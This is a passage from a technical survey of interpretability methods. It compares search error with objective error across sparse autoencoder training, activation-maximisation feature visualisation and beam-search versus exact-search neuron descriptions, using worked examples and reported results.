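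This is consistent with Smith's finding that better codes improve reconstruction. If a dictionary's directions are wrong, the best code reconstructs the activation as well as those directions allow, but still describes it in terms of the wrong features.

TopK did much better than the other SAEs on small problems. With 100 features, its dictionary directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, where 1 means the same direction, and its own encoder scored about 0.87 on unfamiliar combinations. With 5,000 features, the advantage disappeared. TopK still activated about the right number of features per input, 10, but only 3% of them were correct. ReLU activated about 120 and JumpReLU about 300, and fewer than 1% of those were correct.

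The encoder still causes some of the error. In an appendix, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that FISTA consistently improved on the SAE encoders, especially for unfamiliar combinations. In another appendix, they call the encoder the bottleneck, but there they compare SAEs with methods that use different dictionaries, so the comparison cannot separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's.

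*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more direct measurement for a TopK-style encoder with a sparsely connected dictionary. The encoder and a version of orthogonal matching pursuit agreed on about 82% of the active features, and refitting the coefficients reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. This gap is small, but the pursuit method selected its features in a single step, much as the encoder does, so a search that selected them differently might find a larger one.

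A stronger search for codes can make the features worse. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs that run matching pursuit as their encoder during training. As the true features were squeezed into fewer dimensions and overlapped more, other SAEs explained less of the variation in the activations. The matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, but their features were less like the true ones. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), these encoders use accidental overlaps between the true directions to improve reconstruction. This is objective error, because the score under the objective improved while the features got worse.

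### How dictionary training can stall

Dictionary training has to find the encoder and the dictionary together, and it can stop at many poor solutions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one with two features and two SAE neurons. The features are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur together, and only the more active neuron can fire.

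The ideal SAE gives each feature its own neuron and has a loss of 0. Suppose instead that neuron 1 has encoder weights (1, 1), so it fires with strength 1 for either feature, and its dictionary direction is (½, ½). Neuron 2 has only zeros and never fires. For each feature, the output is (½, ½), so the squared error is

(½)² + (½)² = ½

The two errors add up to a loss of 1.

Changing only the dictionary does not lower the loss. Neuron 2 never fires, so its direction has no effect, and (½, ½) is already the best compromise for neuron 1. Changing only the encoder does not lower the loss either, because neuron 2 would still output zeros if it fired. The SAE is therefore a partial optimum.

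A partial optimum is weaker than a local optimum, where small changes to both parts at once can't lower the loss either. Suppose a single neuron has encoder weight w and dictionary weight v, and its loss is (1 − vw)². When both weights are 0, changing either one alone leaves the loss at 1, but raising both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.98. This point is therefore a partial optimum but not a local one. Gradient descent changes both weights together, so it would escape this point after a slight disturbance.

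Tang and colleagues' two-neuron example is harder to escape because it is also a local optimum. After any small change, neuron 1 is still the more active neuron for both features, so it must produce both outputs as multiples of one direction, and no direction brings the loss below 1.

They prove that such partial optima are widespread. When there are at least as many neurons as features, an encoder may still divide the features so that at least one neuron is responsible for several. Every division of this kind that an encoder can produce has a partial optimum with a loss above zero. At least one neuron is also dead, meaning that it never fires, because there are more neurons than groups of features.

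The theorem shows where training could stall but not how often it does. It also uses a simplified loss that measures only reconstruction and assumes that features rarely occur together. Poor optimisation may still have visible effects in practice, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that it is one reason SAEs find different features in different models.

### Reviving dead neurons

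A dead neuron cannot recover by gradient descent, because a ReLU that always outputs zero also has a gradient of zero. The sparsity penalty makes neurons more likely to die, because it pushes their activations down whenever they fire. One SAE that Conmy and Nanda used for GPT-2 XL had 131,072 features, most of which were dead.

Neuron resampling periodically resets dead neurons' encoder weights and dictionary directions, aiming them at activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. In the two-feature example, a researcher could give neuron 2 encoder weights of (0, 2) and a direction of (0, ½). Neuron 2 would then fire with strength 2 for the second feature, more strongly than neuron 1, and output exactly (0, 1). The loss would fall from 1 to ½, and further training could then specialise neuron 1 in the first feature.

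Tang and colleagues tested resampling on an SAE with 131,072 neurons, trained on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it for 30,000 steps of 4,096 activations each, with resampling after 5,000 steps. Its final loss was lower than that of the same SAE trained without resampling, so some of the loss after ordinary training was due to search error.

In the same Google DeepMind update, Senthooran Rajamanoharan compared resampling with "ghost grads", an extra loss term that gives dead neurons a gradient. The original version usually did worse than resampling. It became competitive when Rajamanoharan multiplied the term by the fraction of neurons that were dead, which prevented very large updates when only a few were dead. Similar patterns appeared in models from one layer up to 2.8 billion parameters. A trained dictionary can therefore depend on a small detail of the training procedure, even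 when the main objective stays the same.

### Anchoring some of the features

Tang and colleagues also propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some encoder weights and dictionary directions towards features the researcher already knows. They tested it on synthetic activations with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, using an SAE with 16,000 neurons. They counted a feature as recovered if some neuron's encoder direction had a similarity above 0.95 to it, and they reported results only for features they had not anchored.

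| Method | Recovered without anchoring | Recovered with anchoring | Average best similarity, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 → 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 → 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 → 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 → 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 → 0.985 |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of activations rather than for each activation. Matryoshka SAEs train small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. Anchoring helped all five methods, but the choice of SAE mattered far more.

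The gains look much larger on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that links images with text. The anchors were the average embeddings of 30 image classes. For TopK, the average best similarity to class averages rose from 0.517 to 0.851, and the share recovered rose from 0% to 24.1%. This is weaker evidence because success was measured against the same class averages used as anchors. The averages of similar classes may also be alike enough for one anchored neuron to match several.

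Anchoring changes the objective and supplies new information, so it does not measure search error. It narrows the choice between dictionaries that score the same on the original objective.

### Whether a different optimiser finds better dictionaries

In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries without an SAE. Their method, a faster version of the classical KSVD algorithm, alternates between two steps. The first computes codes by matching pursuit. The second takes each direction in turn and replaces it with the one that best fits what the other directions leave unexplained in the activations that use that direction. Each replacement also updates its coefficients.

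In a comparison using 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, DB-KSVD did about as well as several kinds of SAE on most of the six measures in SAEBench, a standard benchmark, but less well on automatic scoring of feature descriptions. On image embeddings from DINOv2-B, it explained 81.7% of the variance, compared with 79.4% for the SAE, but simple classifiers based on single DB-KSVD features were less accurate, at 89.3% compared with 93.2% for the SAE.

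Valentin and colleagues conclude that SAEs find strong solutions and suggest that both methods may be close to the limit. The agreement between the two methods is some evidence against a large search error that would be easy to remove. But it does not bound the optimality gap, because two local searches can both stop far from the best dictionary.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues saw this on their synthetic data. With 100 features, classical dictionary learning found directions much closer to the truth than most SAEs did. With 5,000 features, the two methods performed alike because both failed, with average similarities of only about 0.2–0.35.

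The practical differences on language models have been small so far. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained simple classifiers on codes from Gemma-2-2B for eight text-classification tasks. Accuracy averaged 95.8% with classical dictionary learning, 94.6% with a TopK SAE, and 95.6% with the raw activations. The 1.2-point gain of classical dictionary learning over the SAE is the combined effect of a different dictionary and different codes.

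### When a perfect score recovers nothing

Even a perfect search would not determine which dictionary is right. Tang and colleagues show that a sparse autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any of the true features. When there are more neurons than features, many combinations of encoder and dictionary satisfy the same equations.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the true features again be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let an SAE have three neurons:

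| Neuron | Encoder weights | Dictionary direction | Fires for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (½, −½) | First feature |
| B | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | Both features |
| C | (−1, 1) | (−½, ½) | Second feature |

For the first feature, A and B fire with strength 1 and their outputs add up to (1, 0). For the second, the outputs of B and C add up to (0, 1). Reconstruction is perfect, but no encoder or dictionary direction is closer than 45 degrees to either true feature. A cap of one active neuron would rule this dictionary out, but a cap of two would allow it. The sparsity setting can therefore determine whether the objective favours the true features.

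The number of active features is difficult to choose because different aims can favour different values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Chanin in which the number that gave the most accurate dictionary directions differed from the number that gave the most accurate pattern of firing.

In practice, too, a high reconstruction score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on synthetic activations with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and number of active features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. This shows that training could find nearly all of the true dictionary in that setting. The other SAEs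 also left much of the variance unexplained, so search error may account for part of their failure.

For some data, the dictionary that reconstructs best may be the wrong one. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that pieces of a concept can reconstruct activations better than the whole concept. Ordinary SAEs for images treat neighbouring patches as unrelated, so nothing in the objective favours a feature that covers a whole object. Mencattini and colleagues added terms that reward agreement between neighbouring patches while still allowing local detail. Recovery of known concepts improved in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On real image activations, the features matched concepts better but reconstruction was worse, so a researcher who judged the two SAEs by reconstruction alone would have kept the less useful one.

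### Why general features acquire exceptions

Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to fire on inputs where a more specific one fires. For example, a neuron may respond to every dog except border collies, which activate a separate neuron. Anyone who relied on the general neuron to detect dogs would miss the collies. Researchers disagree about whether the training objective rewards absorption or absorption results from training getting stuck in a local optimum.

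David Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption*, argue that the sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Suppose a model represents an ordinary dog by the direction g and a border collie by g + c, where g and c are perpendicular unit vectors. A faithful dictionary contains g and c, so it needs one active neuron for an ordinary dog but two for a collie, with coefficients that add up to 2.

An absorbing dictionary replaces c with the combined direction (g + c)/√2. It can represent the collie with only this neuron, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Reconstruction is still perfect, and the sparsity penalty is lower whether the objective counts active neurons or adds up their strengths. The encoder can also produce this code. If the general neuron has encoder weights g − c, it fires with strength 1 for an ordinary dog and 0 for a collie. In this example, the absorbing dictionary is the best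 one under the objective.

Tang and colleagues instead connect absorption to the partial optima where training can stall. They prove that if an encoder can assign a family of related concepts to one neuron, it can also produce the absorption pattern, in which one of those concepts gets a separate neuron and the rest stay together.

Their own loss function complicates this explanation. Suppose four dog breeds are equally common and have perpendicular directions. By the same calculation as in the two-feature example, one neuron for all four gives a reconstruction loss of 3. Giving the border collie its own neuron, and leaving the general dog neuron for the other three breeds, lowers the loss to 2. Giving every breed its own neuron lowers it to 0. So the absorbed pattern is a trap only compared with a dictionary that has a neuron for each breed. Better optimisation would remove the exception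 by replacing the general dog neuron with separate neurons for each breed.

The simplified loss also doesn't fit this problem well. It counts only inputs where one feature appears alone, but a border collie is always also a dog. The reduction in loss that Chanin and colleagues describe comes from inputs where both features are present.

If absorption occurs because it lowers the sparsity penalty, a better search under the same objective should leave it in place or increase it, and only changing the objective will reliably reduce it. If training instead gets stuck in solutions with absorption when solutions with lower loss exist, runs that reach a lower loss should have less absorption, and methods such as resampling should reduce it without changing the objective.

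The results from Valentin and colleagues fit the first explanation better. They added the Matryoshka structure to DB-KSVD, fitting a small group of directions first and then using larger groups to explain what remained. This encourages general directions to cover all of their cases, because the first group has to explain the data without the more specific ones. Absorption improved, but the dictionary preserved the language model's predictions slightly less well. SAEs show a similar trade-off with the Matryoshka structure, so the effect seems to come from the structure rather than a particular optimiser. The evidence is inconclusive because fitting the groups in order also changes the path of the search and might help it avoid getting stuck in poor solutions.

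A more direct test would train on synthetic data with known general and specific features, starting from the true dictionary. If absorption appeared as the loss fell, the objective would be rewarding it. If the true dictionary stayed in place, with a lower loss than ordinary runs reach, those runs would have been stuck at a worse solution.

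## Whether an image that excites a neuron more explains it better

Researchers often can't tell whether a poor sparse autoencoder feature comes from the search or from the objective. The two are easier to separate in feature visualisation, because they can measure how strongly an image excites a neuron and then test whether the image helps people understand that neuron.

### Climbing from a random image

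Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method behind most feature visualisations, activation maximisation. It looks for

x* = the image x of length ρ with the largest activation a(x)

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a fixed length, the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixels more extreme. Erhan and colleagues searched as follows:

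1. Fill the image with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the activation, ∂a/∂x.
3. Replace x with x + ε ∂a/∂x, where ε is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises.

They ran this from nine random starts for each unit, on small networks trained on handwritten digits or on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. But with patches 20 pixels wide, the search no longer settled on a single optimum. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, also warned that the optimisation could get stuck in local optima. They checked a face-detecting neuron by optimising an image and by looking at the 48 test photographs that excited it most,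 and both methods showed faces.

A unit with two pixels is enough to show why the start can matter. Let its activation be

f(x) = max(x1, 0.8 x2)

where neither pixel is negative and the image has length 1. The candidates then form a quarter of a circle, running from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The activation peaks at both ends, at 1 for (1, 0) and at 0.8 for (0, 1).

Suppose the search starts at (0.6, 0.8). There, 0.8 x2 is 0.64, which is larger than x1, so the gradient is (0, 0.8) and only the second pixel grows. With a step size of 0.5, the image becomes (0.6, 1.2), and rescaling gives about (0.45, 0.89), where the activation is 0.72. Further steps lead to (0, 1), where the search stops 0.2 below the best score. A search that starts at (0.7, 0.71) leads to (1, 0) instead.

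The dividing line is x1 = 0.8 x2, at an angle of 51.3 degrees. If a researcher draws starting points uniformly along the quarter circle, (90 − 51.3)/90, or about 43%, end at the lower peak. Drawing each pixel uniformly between 0 and 1, as Erhan and colleagues did, would make the share 40%.

Restarts fix this search error with little compute. The chance that five uniform starts all end at the lower peak is about 1.5%, so a researcher who keeps the best of five will almost always report (1, 0). But that report is incomplete for someone who wants to know everything the unit detects, because it leaves out the second pixel, which can also excite the unit strongly.

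### Neurons that respond to several kinds of thing

Many real neurons resemble this unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) call them multifaceted in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. In the image classifier they studied, the output neuron for "grocery store" responds both to rows of produce and to a shopfront seen from the car park. An ordinary search can mix fragments of these facets in one picture.

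Random restarts may not separate the facets. In a survey, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, report that different random starts often lead to similar images. The 2016 method therefore takes its starts from photographs:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network, and record the activations in a late layer.
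2. Compress these activations to two dimensions and divide the photographs into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Start one search from each of the ten average images.

For the "bell pepper" neuron, the results included a single red pepper, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", they included rows of seats and the outside of the building by day and night. Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to hidden neurons, using the 1,000 validation images that excited each neuron most, and found more facets in higher layers than in lower ones.

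These pictures are good evidence that one optimised image can leave out much of what a neuron responds to. They are weaker evidence about how many facets a neuron has, because the method always makes ten clusters. Some of the colour and layout may also come from the starting photographs rather than the neuron.

*Feature Visualization* instead changes the objective, optimising several images together and rewarding differences between them. One neuron's ordinary visualisation had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the top of a dog's head. The varied images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the neuron seemed to detect fur texture more generally. One of the photographs that excited it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, rewarding differences can also add unrelated details to the images.

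### Why researchers hold the search back

Better search can find some of the missed facets, but it doesn't remove the noisy images that an unrestrained search produces, because those images score very well. Researchers have dealt with this noise mainly by preventing the search from reaching such images.

One way is to maximise

a(x) − λR(x)

where R is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets its weight. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This suppresses speckle, but it also suppresses real edges.

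Another way is to move the image at random. In the standard recipe from *Feature Visualization*, each of the 2,560 steps shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

The recipe balances coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier parametrisation, which describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Higher frequencies correspond to finer detail. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the parametrisation only speeds up the ascent or also leads it to different optima. The ascent had not converged, since it kept improving as they multiplied the number of steps. But with every other restraint switched off, the Fourier version still produced less fine noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also suggested that the parametrisation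 may change which optimum a given starting point leads to.

### Fixing the strength of each wave

The 2017 recipe worked poorly on deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the images it produced for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Their method, MACO, prevents this excess.

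Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is how far it is shifted. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The method is based on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise, and the method needs only two random changes at each step, a crop and added noise.

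Fel and colleagues made 500 images with each method for three networks, each image aimed at one class of object. They measured the distance between the network's internal representations of these images and of real photographs of the same class. They also recorded how often six other classifiers recognised the intended class in the images. The averages over the six classifiers are calculated here from their separate scores.

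| Network | Distance from real photographs, 2017 recipe | Distance, MACO | Recognised by other classifiers, 2017 recipe | Recognised, MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 | 1,473 | 40% | 81% |
| ViT | 1,817 | 1,097 | 40% | 64% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 | 1,248 | 38% | 91% |

Another measure, which compares the whole set of images with real photographs, improved by only 2–8%. Some gain in realism is expected, because MACO builds the frequencies of photographs into its images. Recognition by other classifiers is better evidence that the images contain features of the right class.

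In a separate test on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed the random changes. The activation here is the network's raw score for the class.

| Method | Activation | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with cropping and noise | 5.05 | 618 |
| MACO with noise only | 8.18 | 680 |
| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 707 |
| 2017 recipe with random changes | 3.22 | 673 |
| 2017 recipe without them | 12.4 | 736 |

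For both methods, the images with the highest activation were the least like photographs. The standard 2017 images have an optimality gap of at least 9.2 if the objective is activation alone, and researchers accept that gap on purpose. But the comparison shows no search error if the objective is to keep the activation high under random changes.

### Whether the images help people predict a network

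A realistic image may still explain little. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use images that excite part of a network to predict what else would excite it. They used the classifier Inception V1 and studied its feature maps, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions. Participants saw reference images for one feature map, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The references were either images optimised with the 2017 method or photographs that strongly excited the feature map.

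In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and they did little better than that without reference images. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they were right. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, photographs had the same advantage for experts and lay people. With just one reference image, the scores were 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs.

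So the optimised images were informative, but less so than a simple look through the dataset. The test somewhat favours photographs, since people chose between two photographs from the extremes of the same dataset. It also can't show whether people knew which part of a photograph mattered. If a neuron responds to birds, and most of its top photographs show a bird on a branch, a person who thinks it detects branches may still choose correctly. The main advantage *Feature Visualization* claims for optimisation is that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them.

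The human study by Fel and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Its 174 participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would excite the unit more. They did significantly better with MACO images than with images from the 2017 recipe, which gave no significant benefit over having no images. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the two older networks. The study did not include photographs as reference images, so it does not show whether MACO images now help more than photographs do.

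### What even a perfect maximum leaves open

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes optimised images as it does photographs. They made images for the output units of Inception V1, where each unit's class is known, and compared the activations that these images and photographs produced in every earlier layer. Their similarity score is 1 if an optimised image matches photographs of its class as well as those photographs match each other. It is 0 if the image matches them no better than photographs of different classes match each other.

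The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The low scores extended into layers that researchers associate with parts of objects, so the high activation at the output came about largely by a different route from the one photographs take. Differences in the early layers alone might have been harmless, since a sketch and a photograph of a cat also have different textures.

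They also proved that finding the true maximum would not be enough. For example, the two-pixel unit f has the same best image, (1, 0), as another unit, g(x) = x1, and both have an activation of 1 there. Perfect visualisations of the two units would therefore be identical, even though f gives 0.8 for the image (0, 1) and g gives 0.

The theorem assumes that the researcher has more information: the images that excite the neuron most and least, and the exact activation for each. If the researcher guesses that any other image's activation is halfway between these two, the error is at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues show that no method of interpreting the images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Such guarantees are possible under strong assumptions,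 for example that the activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

This is a worst-case result, and the participants who scored 82% show that visualisations can help in practice. But it shows that better optimisation alone would not make them reliable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to explore rather than confirm, and always alongside other methods such as real examples. Someone who controls a network can also deliberately make its visualisations misleading.

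### What newer work adds

Researchers have applied the older methods to new targets. *SALVE* (2025) uses total variation and random transformations to visualise features of a sparse autoencoder, while *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO images as a step towards explanations in words. *VITAL* (2025) changes the objective again, so that the features an image produces inside the network are distributed like those of real images. Participants in its two user studies found the results easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

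In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts human brain activity from video. They optimised still images to raise the predicted activity of seven brain regions, with five starts for each region. For a region known to prefer faces, all five starts produced face-like features, but the image with the highest predicted activity was not clearly the most face-like. Their optimised image raised the predicted activity to 0.339, compared with 0.080 for the one face photograph they tried. Allowing colour raised it slightly further, to 0.343, but also added fine noise.

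Bladon and Bent recommend looking at the images from all the restarts and choosing one, instead of taking the one with the highest score. That is reasonable when researchers already know that the region prefers faces, but with an unfamiliar neuron they may choose the image that fits their guess. Bladon and Bent's own display of the five face images includes a substitute, the clearest face their method had ever produced.

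Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that a maximum is the wrong thing to look for, because the highest point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical example. If each of an image's 10,000 pixels varies independently around grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but almost every image drawn from the distribution is speckled.

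They propose sampling images from

q(x) = p(x) e^{βs(x)} / Z

where p(x) is how probable x is as a natural image, s(x) is the activation, β sets how much the activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. Suppose 90% of images have an activation of 1 and the other 10% have an activation of 3. With β = 1, the strongly exciting images rise to 45% of the sample and the others fall to 55%, whereas a maximiser would show only the strongly exciting ones. In practice, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, and push each step towards higher activation.

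They compared this with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce exciting images. They tested 100 features from the vision model DINOv3 and tuned every method so that its images activated the features about as strongly as the top photographs did. Four people and two AI models, who did not know which method had made the images, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept.

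| Method | Average activation | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| Sampling with a diffusion model | 16.20 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

MACO had the highest activation, but people rated its images a point lower than the sampled ones. Very different images can produce similar activation. In another test, Zhou and colleagues also steered the sampling towards a text prompt, and as they strengthened the steering, the images changed greatly in content while the activation stayed between about 16 and 18.

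These ratings measure whether a set of images has a clear theme, not whether the theme is right. A diffusion model tends to produce recognisable things, and Zhou and colleagues accept that it may miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to. They did not ask the raters to judge real photographs or to predict activations, so the sampled images have not yet been put through the test in which photographs did better than the 2017 method.

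## How often neuron descriptions found by search are not the best available

When a method finds an image that excites a neuron, people still have to describe in words what the neuron detects. Other methods search for the description directly. For one of them, researchers can now compute the best possible description and measure exactly how far the search result falls short of it. This difference, called the optimality gap, is the most direct measurement of search error in interpretability.

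### Formulas for where a neuron fires

The method needs images whose regions are labeled with terms such as "table", "white" or "dining room". A neuron in a convolutional network has an activation at every position in an image, because the network applies the same small detectors everywhere. Researchers mark the positions where the neuron's activation is highest, usually the top 0.5%, and look for the label that best matches them. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of positions that are in both the marked area and the labeled area divided by the number that are in either.

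An early method, Network Dissection, tries every label, so it always finds the best single label. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to one thing only in certain settings. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended the method to compositional explanations, which join labels with OR, AND and AND NOT. With 1,198 labels, there are about 15 billion formulas of three labels, too many to score one by one, so they used beam search.

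### How beam search loses the best formula

Suppose a neuron fires at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the dataset has three concepts:

| Formula | Positions where it is true | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| B | 1, 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| C | 3, 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| A OR C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| B OR C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/4 = 1.0 |

A beam search of width 1 keeps only the best formula at each step. It first keeps A, and the best extension of A is "A OR C", which scores 0.8. Adding B to that doesn't raise the score. The search never tries "B OR C" because it kept neither B nor C after the first step.

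A beam of width 2 would keep A and either B or C, so it would find the perfect formula. With more than a thousand concepts, though, misleading starts like A may fill a much wider beam.

### How a bound makes exact search possible

La Rosa and Gilpin avoid scoring most formulas by working out how good their extensions could possibly be. They rewrite the score as

IoU = I / (|N| + E)

where |N| is the number of positions where the neuron fires, I is the number of those where the formula is true, and E is the number of extras, where the formula is true but the neuron is silent. The largest I and the smallest E that any extension could reach give an upper bound on its score.

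In the example, suppose formulas can have at most two concepts. If a formula starts with A, there are three ways to continue:

- OR can raise I to 4 but cannot remove the extra at position 5, so the score is at most 4/5.
- AND can remove the extra but cannot raise I above 3, so the score is at most 3/4.
- AND NOT removes only positions that the second concept also covers. Neither B nor C covers position 5, so the score is at most 3/5.

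A formula that starts with B and continues with OR has a bound of 4/4. The search therefore tries B first, finds "B OR C", and discards every formula that starts with A without scoring any of them.

The bounds are exact at positions with a single label, because OR adds these positions together, AND removes them all, and AND NOT leaves them unchanged. Where labels overlap, the counts give only a range. For example, if a formula and a concept each cover three of the same five positions, they share at least one and at most three.

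The full algorithm first bounds each partial formula using totals for the whole dataset, which is quick but rough. When a partial formula reaches the front of the queue, the algorithm recomputes its bound image by image. If the formula is still at the front, the algorithm extends it with every concept and connective, or scores it exactly if it is complete. Whenever some formula is certain to reach a given score, the algorithm drops every formula whose upper bound is below that score. Since an upper bound is never too low, this cannot drop the best formula.

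La Rosa and Gilpin timed the search on 50 random neurons from the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, a network that recognises scenes. They limited formulas to three concepts and used a beam width of 5.

| Dataset | Concepts | Overlapping labels | Exact search, seconds per neuron | Ordinary beam search | Beam search guided by the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | No | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
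| Ade20K | 847 | No | 91 | 450 | 12 |
| Broden | 1,198 | Yes | 5,768 | 5,929 | 123 |

On Broden, the exact search fully scored an average of 47 formulas per neuron, compared with 53,775 for ordinary beam search, but it also estimated bounds for more than 100 million formulas. It took about as long as the method researchers had been using. The guided beam search is faster, finding the same formulas as ordinary beam search in about a fiftieth of the time. At 96 minutes per neuron, an exact search of all 512 neurons in the layer would take about 34 days on one machine.

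### How often beam search misses

La Rosa and Gilpin compared beam search with exact search on Broden for three networks. They report that 10–40% of the beam-search formulas were not optimal. This count includes formulas that connect the concepts differently from the exact search's answer but score the same, which are equally good alternatives rather than search errors. The third and fourth columns below separate these cases, using La Rosa and Gilpin's breakdown.

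| Network | Neurons with a different formula | With a lower score than the optimum | With different concepts | Average IoU where the formulas differ, beam → exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 7% | 7% | 0.073 → 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 23% | 21% | 0.046 → 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 28% | 28% | 0.039 → 0.041 |

Search error affects between 7% and 28% of neurons, and it nearly always changes which concepts the formula names. But the difference in score is small. Where the formulas differ, beam search reaches about 95% of the best score on average.

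Even with a perfect search, a much larger shortfall remains. An IoU of 0.077 means that the neuron and the formula agree on fewer than 8% of the positions where either is active. No search can improve on that without longer formulas, other concepts or a different way of marking where the neuron fires.

Beam search makes the most errors on DenseNet161, but they matter least there. La Rosa and Gilpin treat a neuron as uninterpretable if its IoU is below 0.04, and the DenseNet161 neurons whose beam search formula differs from the best one have an average IoU of almost exactly 0.04. For many of them, even the best description is poor.

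The errors also occur when the analysis includes more than the very strongest activations. With a broader range of activations for 50 DenseNet161 neurons, a third of the beam-search formulas still differed from the exact ones.

### What the better formulas say

La Rosa and Gilpin print the first nine differing neurons from each network, 27 in all. In 24 of them, the two formulas name different concepts. These four show the range:

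| Network | Beam search | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof: 0.1632 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof: 0.1633 |
| ResNet18 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp: 0.0451 | (table OR chair) AND dining room: 0.0508 |
| AlexNet | (floor AND yellow) OR ballroom: 0.0426 | (yellow OR airport terminal) AND floor: 0.0525 |
| AlexNet | (road AND street) AND NOT white: 0.0281 | (waiting room OR home poolroom) AND floor: 0.0313 |

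The first change hardly matters because the two scores are so close that another set of images could reverse their order. La Rosa and Gilpin compare the scores only on the images used in the search. An exact search removes search error on that sample but not estimation error.

The second pair shows a typical failure. "Table OR chair" matches furniture in every kind of room, so it scores badly until "AND dining room" narrows it down. Beam search must have dropped "table OR chair", or both of its parts, before that step. It kept "table AND dining room" instead. Adding chairs in dining rooms to that description would have taken two more concepts, but the search could add only one, and it added lamps.

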